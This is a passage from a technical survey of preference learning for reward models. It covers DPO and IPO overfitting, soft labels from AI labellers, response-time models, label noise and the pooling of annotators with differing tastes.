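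When questions share options, answers to other questions usually stop this growth, because an option that wins one comparison may lose another. But if one option has won all its comparisons, raising its utility always improves the fit. A fixed set of options has a finite best fit only if no group of them has won every comparison against the rest. Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that reward models avoid infinite gaps in practice partly because neural networks are smooth and give similar responses similar scores.

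The argument became prominent in a debate about *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Instead, it calculates a reward by comparing how likely the language model is to give an answer now with how likely it was before this training. A setting τ controls how strongly the method should keep the model close to its starting point.

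Azar, Rowland and colleagues argued in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024, first circulated in October 2023) that this restraint can fail completely. Suppose people prefer one answer to another with probability 0.8, but the few recorded comparisons all favour the first. The best-fitting reward gap is then infinite, so the fitted model never gives the second answer, however large τ is.

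Their alternative, *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), rewards an answer for its probability of winning instead of its log-odds. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, a unanimous record has a limited effect. The table shows how often the fitted model would give the preferred answer if the original model gave both equally often.

| Method and setting | Fitted to the true probability, 0.8 | Fitted to one recorded win |
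|---|---|---|
| DPO, τ = 1 | 80% | 100% |
| DPO, τ = 10 | 53% | 100% |
| IPO, τ = 1 | 57% | 62% |
| IPO, τ = 10 | 51% | 51% |

Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on toy problems with three or four possible answers. When one of three answers had won both its comparisons, DPO moved all the probability to it at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed near the starting point when τ was large. The opposite case, where an answer never wins, is probably more common in real data, because an answer that appears only once or twice may lose every time. DPO then drives its probability to zero on almost no evidence.

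They also suggested why the older method, with a separate reward model, is less affected. Developers regularise the reward model, so it does not fit the 0s and 1s exactly, and its gaps stay finite. DPO removes the separate reward model, so it loses this protection.

The argument describes where training would end if it continued indefinitely, but developers stop much earlier. *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) therefore analyses DPO after a finite number of gradient steps. The paper shows that, under certain conditions, the trained model can tell preferred answers from rejected ones on new data with high probability.

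*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that a version of IPO that collects new comparisons during training is equivalent to Nash-MD, a game-theoretic algorithm. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes two variants of DPO, one with a different penalty and one with added supervised training. Their guarantees require the data to cover only one good way of answering instead of all possible ones. For settings simple enough to list every possible answer, the paper proves a similar guarantee for its own method, which trains several small models on separate parts of the data.

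*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) cites the overfitting argument but keeps the standard DPO loss, so that its experiments isolate the effect of changing the training pairs.

### Repeating questions or asking new ones

A learner limited to m answers could ask m different questions once each or m/L questions L times each. Averaging the L answers to each question reduces the noise variance to p(1 − p)/L, but leaves only m/L averages. These effects cancel in the gradient, so the noise term has the same typical size either way and repetition does not lower the error floor.

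The likelihood for a repeated question depends only on the number of wins. It is the same for L answers to one question as for L answers to different questions with the same utility gap, although each new question also provides a new equation.

Sankagiri and colleagues' smaller simulation used about 13,000 expected outcomes to recover a table with 1,488 free parameters. A learner with 13,000 random answers that repeated each question 79 times could ask only about 165 questions, fewer than one for each of the 200 people. This would give far too few equations to recover the table, even if every average were exact. Repeating all 13,000 questions 79 times would take about a million answers. The typical error in a utility gap would then be about 0.08 by the classical formula used earlier, and asking a million different questions once each would give the same accuracy.

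Repeating comparisons makes more sense when there are few options. Fifty football teams form only 1,225 pairs, so any set of more than 1,225 results must contain repeats. Repetition also lets a learner use an algorithm that averages the outcomes for each pair and inverts the averages, but a learner that uses the likelihood doesn't need to invert anything.

Research on language models has mostly focused on choosing better comparisons to label. *ActiveDPO* (2025) selects a fixed number of answer pairs from a large unlabelled pool for people to judge, aiming to improve the trained model as much as possible.

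### Probabilities from an AI labeller

When a language model judges which of two answers is better, it assigns a probability to each possible verdict. A developer can record one of these probabilities, such as 0.73, as a *soft label* instead of recording only the verdict. With this label as w, the logistic loss is minimized at a finite gap (about 1 for a label of 0.73), so the gap no longer diverges.

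*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) computes soft labels under the Bradley–Terry model. Language models often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the method presents each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities. If the language model gives an answer a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, its soft label is 0.7.

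The experiments compared training on soft labels with training on yes-or-no labels made from the same probabilities. Because the labeller is the same in both cases, this is a fair test of whether the extra detail helps. The new methods did significantly better than those using yes-or-no labels (p < 0.01). They also did better than soft-label methods that average the losses for the two possible verdicts, weighted by the soft label. Sankagiri and colleagues use this weighted average as their loss with expected outcomes. It recovers utilities from exact probabilities, but it was not the best loss for training in these experiments.

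A soft label is the expected outcome of the labeller's choice, which may differ from a person's. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (2024) describes AI feedback as a surrogate for human preference, but using it that way requires separate evidence that the two agree. If people choose an answer 60 per cent of the time but the labeller gives it 0.9, the learner would infer a utility gap of 2.20, when the human gap is 0.41. More precise soft labels would reduce the uncertainty around the learner's estimate without correcting this error.

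One check is to collect the pairs that the labeller scored near 0.7 and see whether people choose the favoured answer about 70 per cent of the time. But a labeller could pass this test by giving 0.7 both to pairs where people split 50–50 and to pairs where they split 90–10. Every utility gap inferred from those scores would then be wrong, even though their average is right.

Soft labels can still nearly satisfy the noiseless assumption, because a fixed model with a fixed prompt returns the same probability each time. If the labeller's probabilities followed the Bradley–Terry model and its utilities had low rank, the theorem of Sankagiri and colleagues would apply, and those utilities could be recovered.

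### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. The *drift-diffusion model*, a standard model in psychology, formalizes this by treating a decision as a random walk between two barriers, one for each option. The walk drifts towards the better option at a speed proportional to the utility gap, and the person chooses the option whose barrier it reaches first. If we ignore the decision times, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

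*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses the fact that, in the model, the average choice divided by the average response time is proportional to the utility gap when choices are recorded as 1 and −1. When the gap is large, nearly every choice is the same, but the average time keeps falling as the gap grows.

Their large-sample formulas give how many answers to one repeated question a learner needs to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.25. Times below are in units of the average time an indifferent person takes to answer.

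| Utility gap | Average time | Answers needed, choices only | Answers needed, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 81 | 69 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 350 | 110 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 2,400 | 160 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 350,000 | 320 |

Response times add little information to choices when preferences are weak, but a great deal when they are strong. With choices alone, the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with the strength of preference between the two options. With response times as well, the variance grows only in proportion to that strength.

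In practice, each question may appear only once, so the learner has to estimate the average response time for each question from the times for other questions. Sawarni and colleagues design a loss in which small errors in these estimates cancel to first order, so a rough estimate is good enough. Their guarantee depends on the total number of answers, and no question has to be repeated. In their experiments, this loss gave more accurate reward estimates than learning from choices alone. But they simulated all the response times from the drift-diffusion model, even in the experiment on a real image dataset, so the results don't show that people's response times follow that model.

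Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, tested a related method on real decisions. A hundred people chose between a smaller sum of money now and ten dollars later. The method fitted a separate model to each person's first 100 choices and predicted the remaining 40 or so. It mispredicted 6.3 per cent of these with response times and 7.5 per cent without, a difference of about half a choice per person.

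The estimated preferences changed more. For almost 90 per cent of people, the model with response times implied more patience. The model fitted the response times less well, predicting too wide a spread. About 95 per cent of the times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, compared with the roughly 80 per cent expected if the drift-diffusion model were correct.

Response times can also help when each answer comes from a different, anonymous person. Suppose 40 per cent of people have a utility gap of 5 in favour of the first of two answers, and the other 60 per cent have a gap of −2. The average gap is 0.8, but the first answer wins only 47 per cent of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices would estimate the gap at −0.12 and wrongly rank the second answer higher, however many people took part.

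Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a single choice and its response time give an estimate of the person's gap that is correct on average, if the distance to the barriers is known. On the Bradley–Terry scale, with time in the same units as above, a pick after 0.2 units counts as a gap of 8.0, after 0.5 units as 2.0, after 1 unit as 0.31 and after 2 units as 0.01. Any one estimate can be far off, but the average over many people approaches their average gap. Choices alone do not allow this, because the average choice is a nonlinear function of the gap.

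If the distance to the barriers is unknown, the method estimates it from the fastest answers, whose frequency depends mainly on that distance. This requires the distance to be the same for everyone, meaning everyone is equally cautious. On simulated data and on the choices about money, the method did about as well as one that was given the distance, while the error of the choice-only method stopped falling.

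In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) study a transformer that adapts to a new person from examples of their choices, without further training. They prove that it can mispredict some people's choices even after unlimited yes-or-no examples, and that adding response times removes the problem. The proof concerns a network with a single simplified layer, although they present the result as a limit of binary data even for expressive networks. The layer summarises the examples in an average and applies a fixed linear map, which cannot undo the curvature of the logistic link. Logistic regression on the same yes-or-no answers would recover the person's weights if the questions were varied enough.

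### Tests with real annotations

ResponseRank, Kaufmann and colleagues' method, assumes much less about how signals such as response time relate to preference strength. It requires only that, within a suitable group of comparisons, the order of the signals usually matches the order of the utility gaps. Each group might contain one annotator's answers, since some people answer more slowly than others.

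The method sorts the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest and adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of 0 at the end. It then fits utilities that make this ranking probable. At each position, the probability that a comparison comes next is e raised to its gap, divided by the sum of e raised to the gap of every comparison not yet placed.

Suppose an annotator answers one question in one second and another in two. If the candidate gaps are 2 for the fast answer and 1 for the slow one, the ranking that puts the fast answer first has probability 0.49. Swapping the gaps lowers this to 0.22. Fitting therefore tends to give the faster answer a larger gap. A group with only one comparison gives the usual Bradley–Terry loss, so a dataset can mix comparisons with and without a strength signal.

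In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61 to 83 per cent as much data. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested three real signals on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared chatbot answers and each pair received four annotations. They scored the reward models on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark.

- **Annotator agreement** improved the score by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry model. It matched that model's final score with about 30 per cent fewer pairs.
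- **Stated strength**, where annotators marked each preference as slight or clear, improved the score by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Most preferences had the same label, so the method could rank few of them against each other.
- **Response time** did poorly. The annotators also rated strength, gave reasons and judged several qualities separately, so the recorded times probably measured much more than the choice.

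On MultiPref's own test pairs, some of the benefit came from the form of the loss, since even random rankings beat the Bradley–Terry model, apparently by reducing overfitting. On RewardBench 2, only informative rankings helped.

One way to repeat a comparison is to ask several people the same question and measure how often they agree. This estimates the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the first answer, rather than any one person's choice probability. Four annotations give only a crude estimate. If everyone has the same utilities and answers independently, all four agree 29 per cent of the time when the utility gap is 1 and 82 per cent when it is 3. Unanimity therefore suggests a strong preference but doesn't establish one.

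The 30 per cent saving is measured in pairs rather than annotations, since MultiPref already contained four paid annotations of each pair. The experiment did not test whether spreading the same number of annotations over four times as many pairs would have worked better.

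## When human choices do not follow the assumed model

Averaging out sampling noise reveals people's utilities only if the assumed model gives the right probability for each answer. If annotators carelessly click the wrong button or want different things from one another, more data make the estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to anyone's utilities.

### How consistent real answers are

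In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared chatbot answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on facts about the participant, and the other did not. Ten people returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. The rate was 74 per cent when they had first called one answer much better, and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better.

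These rates are consistent with the Bradley–Terry model. If a person independently picks an option with probability p each time, two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68 per cent corresponds to a p of 0.8 and a utility gap of about 1.4, and the other two rates correspond to gaps of 1.7 and 0.9. With so few repeats, the difference between those two could easily be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so a changed answer was not always a reversal.

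People also often disagree with one another. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, and agreed more often on law and science than on arts and daily life. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels for each item. All three agreed on 39 per cent of items and chose three different labels on 8 per cent.

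The study of research reports treats 71.4 per cent as a practical upper bound on a model's accuracy, but the true limit is probably higher. If 83 per cent of experts preferred the same report in every pair, two experts would agree about 71 per cent of the time, but a model that always picked the more popular report would match 83 per cent of labels. The limit could be between 71 and 83 per cent, depending on how disagreement varies across pairs.

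The same arithmetic applies to AI labellers. *TaP* (2025) reports that human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80 per cent of the time on a sample of 300 prompts, and with language models up to 90 per cent. A labeller that always chose the more popular answer would agree with them about 89 per cent of the time. High agreement on verdicts is therefore weak evidence that a labeller's probabilities match people's.

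Averages over many people can be stable even when individual answers are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human comparisons into random halves and estimated preferences from each. The reliability was about 0.97, where 1 means the halves agree perfectly. However, this check would not reveal a bias that all annotators share, because the bias would appear in both halves.

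### Whether repeated answers are independent

A person's repeated answers may not be independent, because they can remember what they said before. Suppose someone repeats their earlier answer from memory 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise chooses afresh, picking the option they prefer with probability 0.73. Two answers then agree 72 per cent of the time instead of 61 per cent. A learner that assumed independence would infer from this agreement rate a gap of 1.6 instead of 1.

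Dependence between answers also limits how much repeating a question improves accuracy. If any two answers by the same person to the same question have a correlation of 0.1, averaging any number of them is no more accurate than averaging ten independent answers.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants chose between two patients in up to ten sessions, and some choices recurred. The researchers randomly swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features to make repeated choices harder to recognise.

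Annotators may not remember their choices well. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people picked the better of two chatbot answers, and the experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the picked answer for the other one. Participants did not notice 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, so asking annotators to confirm their recorded choices is unlikely to catch many recording errors. Some participants who missed a swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have retained some memory of it.

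Some inconsistency is also systematic. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed ratings of how harmful prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Part of the gap in ratings may come from the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if careless and careful annotators tend to give different answers, collecting more answers from the same mixture of people will not remove the difference.

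### Flipped labels and wrong links

Suppose that 10 per cent of answers, selected at random, are recorded as the opposite of what the person chose. If the true utility gap is 2, the person picks the better option with probability 0.881 under the logistic model. The expected share of recorded answers that favour the better option is 0.9 × 0.881 + 0.1 × 0.119, or 0.805. A learner that fits the logistic model to this share without accounting for the recording errors estimates the gap at about 1.4.

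| True gap | True choice probability | Recorded share with 10% flipped | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.685 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.805 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.862 | 1.83 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.895 | 2.14 |

The estimate stays below 2.2, however large the true gap is. For a gap of 2, the bias in the recorded share exceeds the share's standard error after about 30 answers.

Flipping each answer with probability 0.1 changes the link function from g(x) to 0.1 + 0.8g(x), which levels off at 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0 and 1. The new function is still increasing, so the estimated gaps have the right sign and are ranked correctly by size. If the flip rate is known, subtracting 0.1 from each observed choice share and dividing by 0.8 recovers the true probability.

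An unknown flip rate can be estimated from answers to several questions together, but not from answers to one question, since a share of 0.805 could also come from a utility gap of 1.42 without flips. Suppose three films have utilities 4, 2 and 0, and 10% of answers are flipped. With a logistic link, the recorded share favouring the better film is 0.805 for each neighbouring pair and 0.886 for the outer pair. Without flips, shares of 0.805 for the neighbouring pairs would imply 0.944 for the outer pair. A few hundred answers about the outer pair would be enough to detect this difference, far fewer than it takes to tell a logistic link from a normal one. They would not show whether flipped answers or some other unusual link caused the difference.

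Estimates of label noise also need careful reading, because some of the answers they count as noise may not be mistakes. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite work that puts the noise in HH-RLHF, a popular preference dataset, above 25 per cent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 27 per cent of error-free answers name the less-liked option when the gap is 1.

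Im and Li prove that flipped labels need not harm predictions of which response people prefer. In their simplified setting, there are two types of prompt, and people prefer one response for the first type and the other for the second. The language model represents each prompt as a list of d numbers. The theorem assumes that these lists form two clusters on a sphere, one per type and far enough apart, and that training stops after a limited number of steps. Each of the N labels flips independently with probability ε.

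With high probability, the share of new prompts on which the trained model orders the responses wrongly is then at most

c exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))),

provided that ε is below ½ by at least a term of order ((2 + γ)/γ)√(log N/N). Here γ measures how tight the clusters are, and c is an unspecified constant. With d = 512, the exponential is about 10⁻¹⁵ for γ = 1 but 0.06 for γ = 1/4.

The first training step shows why random flips do so little damage. Each label moves the model towards or away from its prompt's representation. Flipping a share ε of the labels multiplies the average update by 1 − 2ε, which doesn't change its direction when ε is below one half. Random variation in the average over N labels is of order 1/√N, so the direction becomes clear with enough data. The required sample grows roughly like 1/(1 − 2ε)², so a flip rate of 40 per cent needs about 16 times as much data as a rate of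 10 per cent.

Im and Li fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on two sets of statements and flipped between 0 and 50 per cent of the labels. Accuracy withstood higher flip rates on the set whose two types of statement the model represented more distinctly. Both the theorem and these tests count only wrong orderings as errors, so estimating a gap of 2 as 1.4 would count as a success. The flips were also artificial, and the theorem does not cover annotators who make more mistakes on some kinds of prompt than on others in a way that favours one side.

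### Correcting errors with a few clean labels

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) allows the error rate to vary from item to item. Its data are likes and dislikes of single responses, not comparisons. A neural network uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate two rates for each response, the chance that a true like is recorded as a dislike and the chance that a true dislike is recorded as a like. The network adjusts these rates until the corrected labels resemble the trusted labels of similar responses.

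The reward model then trains on a corrected loss. If both flip rates are 10 per cent, the loss for a recorded 1 is 1.125 times the usual loss for a 1, minus 0.125 times the usual loss for a 0. Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the usual loss on the true label. Applying the same correction to comparisons would restore the gap of 2 in the example. Pan and colleagues prove that the correction is right on average if the estimated rates are correct and the two rates for each response sum to less than 1.

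A model trained with the corrected loss can still overfit, even though the loss is right on average. With the logistic loss, the corrected loss for one recorded answer falls without limit as the estimated gap grows, whereas the ordinary loss only approaches zero. The correction would therefore worsen the problem of infinite gaps when each question has only one answer.

In the experiments, the researchers kept 5 per cent of the labels clean and flipped some of the rest. On three datasets, models trained in the ordinary way explained −19, 38 and 65 per cent of the variation in clean test labels (a negative figure means the predictions were worse than always predicting the average). CleanRM explained 34, 48 and 80 per cent, and the best alternative explained 29, 47 and 77 per cent. A version of CleanRM with one flip rate for all responses explained 10, 42 and 69 per cent. CleanRM did not always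 have the smallest average absolute error.

The "clean" labels were the datasets' original annotations, reduced to 0 or 1, so the experiment tested recovery from artificial flips rather than from human mistakes. Pan and colleagues suggest getting clean labels from experts or repeated annotation. For comparisons, using the majority answer as the clean label would be risky because it would treat every honest minority answer as an error. Perfectly corrected comparisons would then be deterministic, and they would not show how strong the preferences are.

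### Pooling people who differ

Suppose half of a film service's viewers value films P, Q and R at 2, 1 and 0, and the other half value them at 0, 1 and 2. P beats Q with probability 0.73 in one group and 0.27 in the other, so the pooled expected outcome is 0.5. It is also 0.5 for the other two pairs. Neither group's utilities can be recovered from these pooled outcomes, even if the outcomes are known exactly and the groups are known to be equal in size with opposite tastes. The pooled outcomes would be the same if the values were 4, 2 and 0 in one group and 0, 2 and 4 in the other, or if every viewer were indifferent between the films.

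This happens with any number of films and any link function that treats the two options symmetrically, because g(x) and g(−x) always average to one half. No amount of data about the pooled outcomes would help.

In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues studied *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) credits them with showing that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to pooled comparisons ranks the options by *Borda count*, and that this ranking can differ greatly from a ranking by average utility. When all pairs are equally common, an option's Borda count is in effect its average probability of beating the others. The best fit then reproduces each option's average win rate, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking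 the options by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

A Borda ranking can go against a majority. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three chatbot answers A, B, C, the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, and everyone always follows their own ranking. A beats both B and C 60 per cent of the time, while B always beats C. The average win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C, so the fitted model puts B first and predicts that A beats B only 42 per cent of the time. Without C in the data, the model would put A first.

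Pooled preferences can be circular. If three equal-sized groups rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Each probability implies a score gap of 0.69, but the gaps around a circle must sum to zero. The best-fitting scores are equal, so the model predicts a probability of 0.5 for every comparison.

Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from features that fail to distinguish between answers, and the other from pooled preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. More detailed features reduce the first part but can increase the second by exposing more circular preferences. In their experiments, the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. But with unlimited data and no limits on the scores, extra features could not raise the lowest achievable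 total loss, because the model could give them no weight.

### Correlated utilities

In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) study populations whose utilities follow a multivariate normal distribution. The model includes the average utility of each option and the correlations between options, which show whether people who like one option tend to like another. They prove that with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations give exactly the same pairwise choice probabilities.

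Asking people to choose the best of three options reveals correlations in their tastes that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose a film, its sequel and an unrelated film have the same average utility. Each wins half its pairwise comparisons, however people's tastes for the three are correlated. If those tastes are independent and equally variable, each film is the favourite of a third of people. If people value the film and its sequel almost identically, the unrelated film is the favourite of half, and the film and its sequel are each the favourite of a quarter.

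Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can learn all the averages and correlations to within ε from about n²/ε² three-way rankings, where n is the number of options. This dependence on n and ε is close to optimal. But the bound also includes a factor of 1/γ²⁴, where γ is the smallest probability of any ordering of any three options. Since γ is at most 1/6, this factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸, so the theorem gives no usable sample size.

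A low-rank model with a row for each person avoids the problem because each answer is linked to the person who gave it. In the example with two groups of viewers, someone who picks P over Q is more likely than average to pick Q over R, and such patterns separate the groups. After centring, the rows are (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1), so the utility matrix has rank one. In one of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' simulations, where people differed but all options were equally popular on average, matrix completion predicted 78 per cent of choices correctly. The correlated model predicted 79 per cent when trained on three-way choices, but only about 50 per cent when trained on pairwise ones.

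This advantage depends on having several answers per person, because if each viewer answers only one question, the rows contain no more information than the pooled data. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues found that matrix completion needed many observations per user to learn the distribution of choices.

Separate rows also fail when one row mixes different tastes. If two viewers, one from each group, share an account and answer equally often, every expected outcome for that account is 0.5, so the learned model represents the account's owner as indifferent. The same can happen with one person whose taste depends on mood or company.

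People may also differ in how consistently they choose. If one person has a utility gap of 2 and another has a gap of 1, but the first person's perceptual errors are twice as large, both choose with the same probabilities. These differences multiply whole rows of the table by constants, so they do not raise its rank, but they prevent us from comparing preference strength between people. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a similar limit in its analysis of whether one annotator's stated preference strength predicts another's agreement. Its test cannot distinguish a larger gap from one that is larger only relative to the noise.

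### What Bradley–Terry fitting returns when the model is false

Pukdee and colleagues start from the choice probabilities for the pairs in the data, without assuming that utilities exist. A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce these probabilities if and only if each answer y can be assigned a positive number h(y) such that the odds of y beating y′ are h(y)/h(y′) for every pair in the data.

One way to satisfy this condition is to draw the winning and losing answers independently for each prompt. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. An answer that makes up 6 per cent of winners and 2 per cent of losers scores ln 3, or about 1.1. Pukdee and colleagues point out that developers can arrange this by taking winners from a "good" generator and losers from a "bad" one. The Bradley–Terry model would then fit the data perfectly,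 but the scores would describe the two generators, not how strongly any person prefers one answer to another.

When the condition fails, fitting by maximum likelihood finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, as measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence weighted by how often each pair appears. The result depends on which comparisons the developers ask for, even with unlimited data. In the example where 60 per cent of people rank A first, the fitted model puts B above A if every pair appears equally often. If A and B are compared ten times as often as the other pairs, the same preferences produce a model that puts A above B and predicts that A beats B 58 per cent of the time.

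If the Bradley–Terry model is true, the weights affect how quickly the learner reaches the answer, but not what the answer is in the limit. Pukdee and colleagues identify two factors that affect this speed. The *margin* is the true utility gap between two options, and the learner orders them correctly whenever its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the margin. *Connectivity*, written λ, measures how well the compared pairs distinguish candidate score functions. It is zero if, for example, people never compare cars with phones.

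For any k above zero, their theorem bounds the share of pairs in the right order by

accuracy ≥ P(margin ≥ k) − D × complexity/(k²λ),

where D is a constant and the complexity term shrinks as the sample grows. A large k makes the last term smaller but leaves fewer pairs with a margin that large.

One experiment used 16 artificial items and a small neural network. Spacing the scores evenly, without changing their order, improved accuracy when there were few comparisons. Choosing losing answers to maximise connectivity helped only when the gaps were large. Poor connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but good connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Computing the best distribution of questions required the true scores, which a real learner does not have.

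### When an approximate model is good enough

Many applications need only the right order or a good prediction. An unknown increasing link function, or a constant flip rate below one half, does not change which option in each pair is chosen more often. Small errors in the estimated utility gaps reverse the order only of nearly tied options, where choosing the wrong one usually does little harm.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, offer a further defence of pooled data. Most datasets contain one label per pair, and they prove that a reward model fitted to such labels gives the highest score to any answer that beats every other answer in the recorded labels. That answer need not beat every other answer in the population. In the example with A, B and C, suppose a different random person labels each pair. A wins both its comparisons with probability 0.36, B wins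 both of its with probability 0.40, and otherwise the labels form a circle.

Xiao and colleagues also propose collecting several labels per pair and training on the majority verdict. With enough labels, A would win, as the majority prefers. But the procedure discards the size of each majority, so it suits a developer who wants the most popular answer better than one who wants to know how strongly people prefer it.

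On real data, simple models often predict nearly as well as richer ones. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues compared their correlated model with a model that uses one shared set of utilities, on film ratings, jokes and sushi rankings. The correlated model was usually more accurate by no more than about one percentage point. The largest difference was on a sushi dataset where everyone had ranked every item. There the correlated model was 68 per cent accurate and the shared-utility model 66 per cent.

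Even a small difference in accuracy can matter for decisions. Under the shared-utility model, the best menu of two kinds of sushi was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which are both popular. The correlated model replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion but appeals to people who care less for tuna. More people found their favourite on this second menu.
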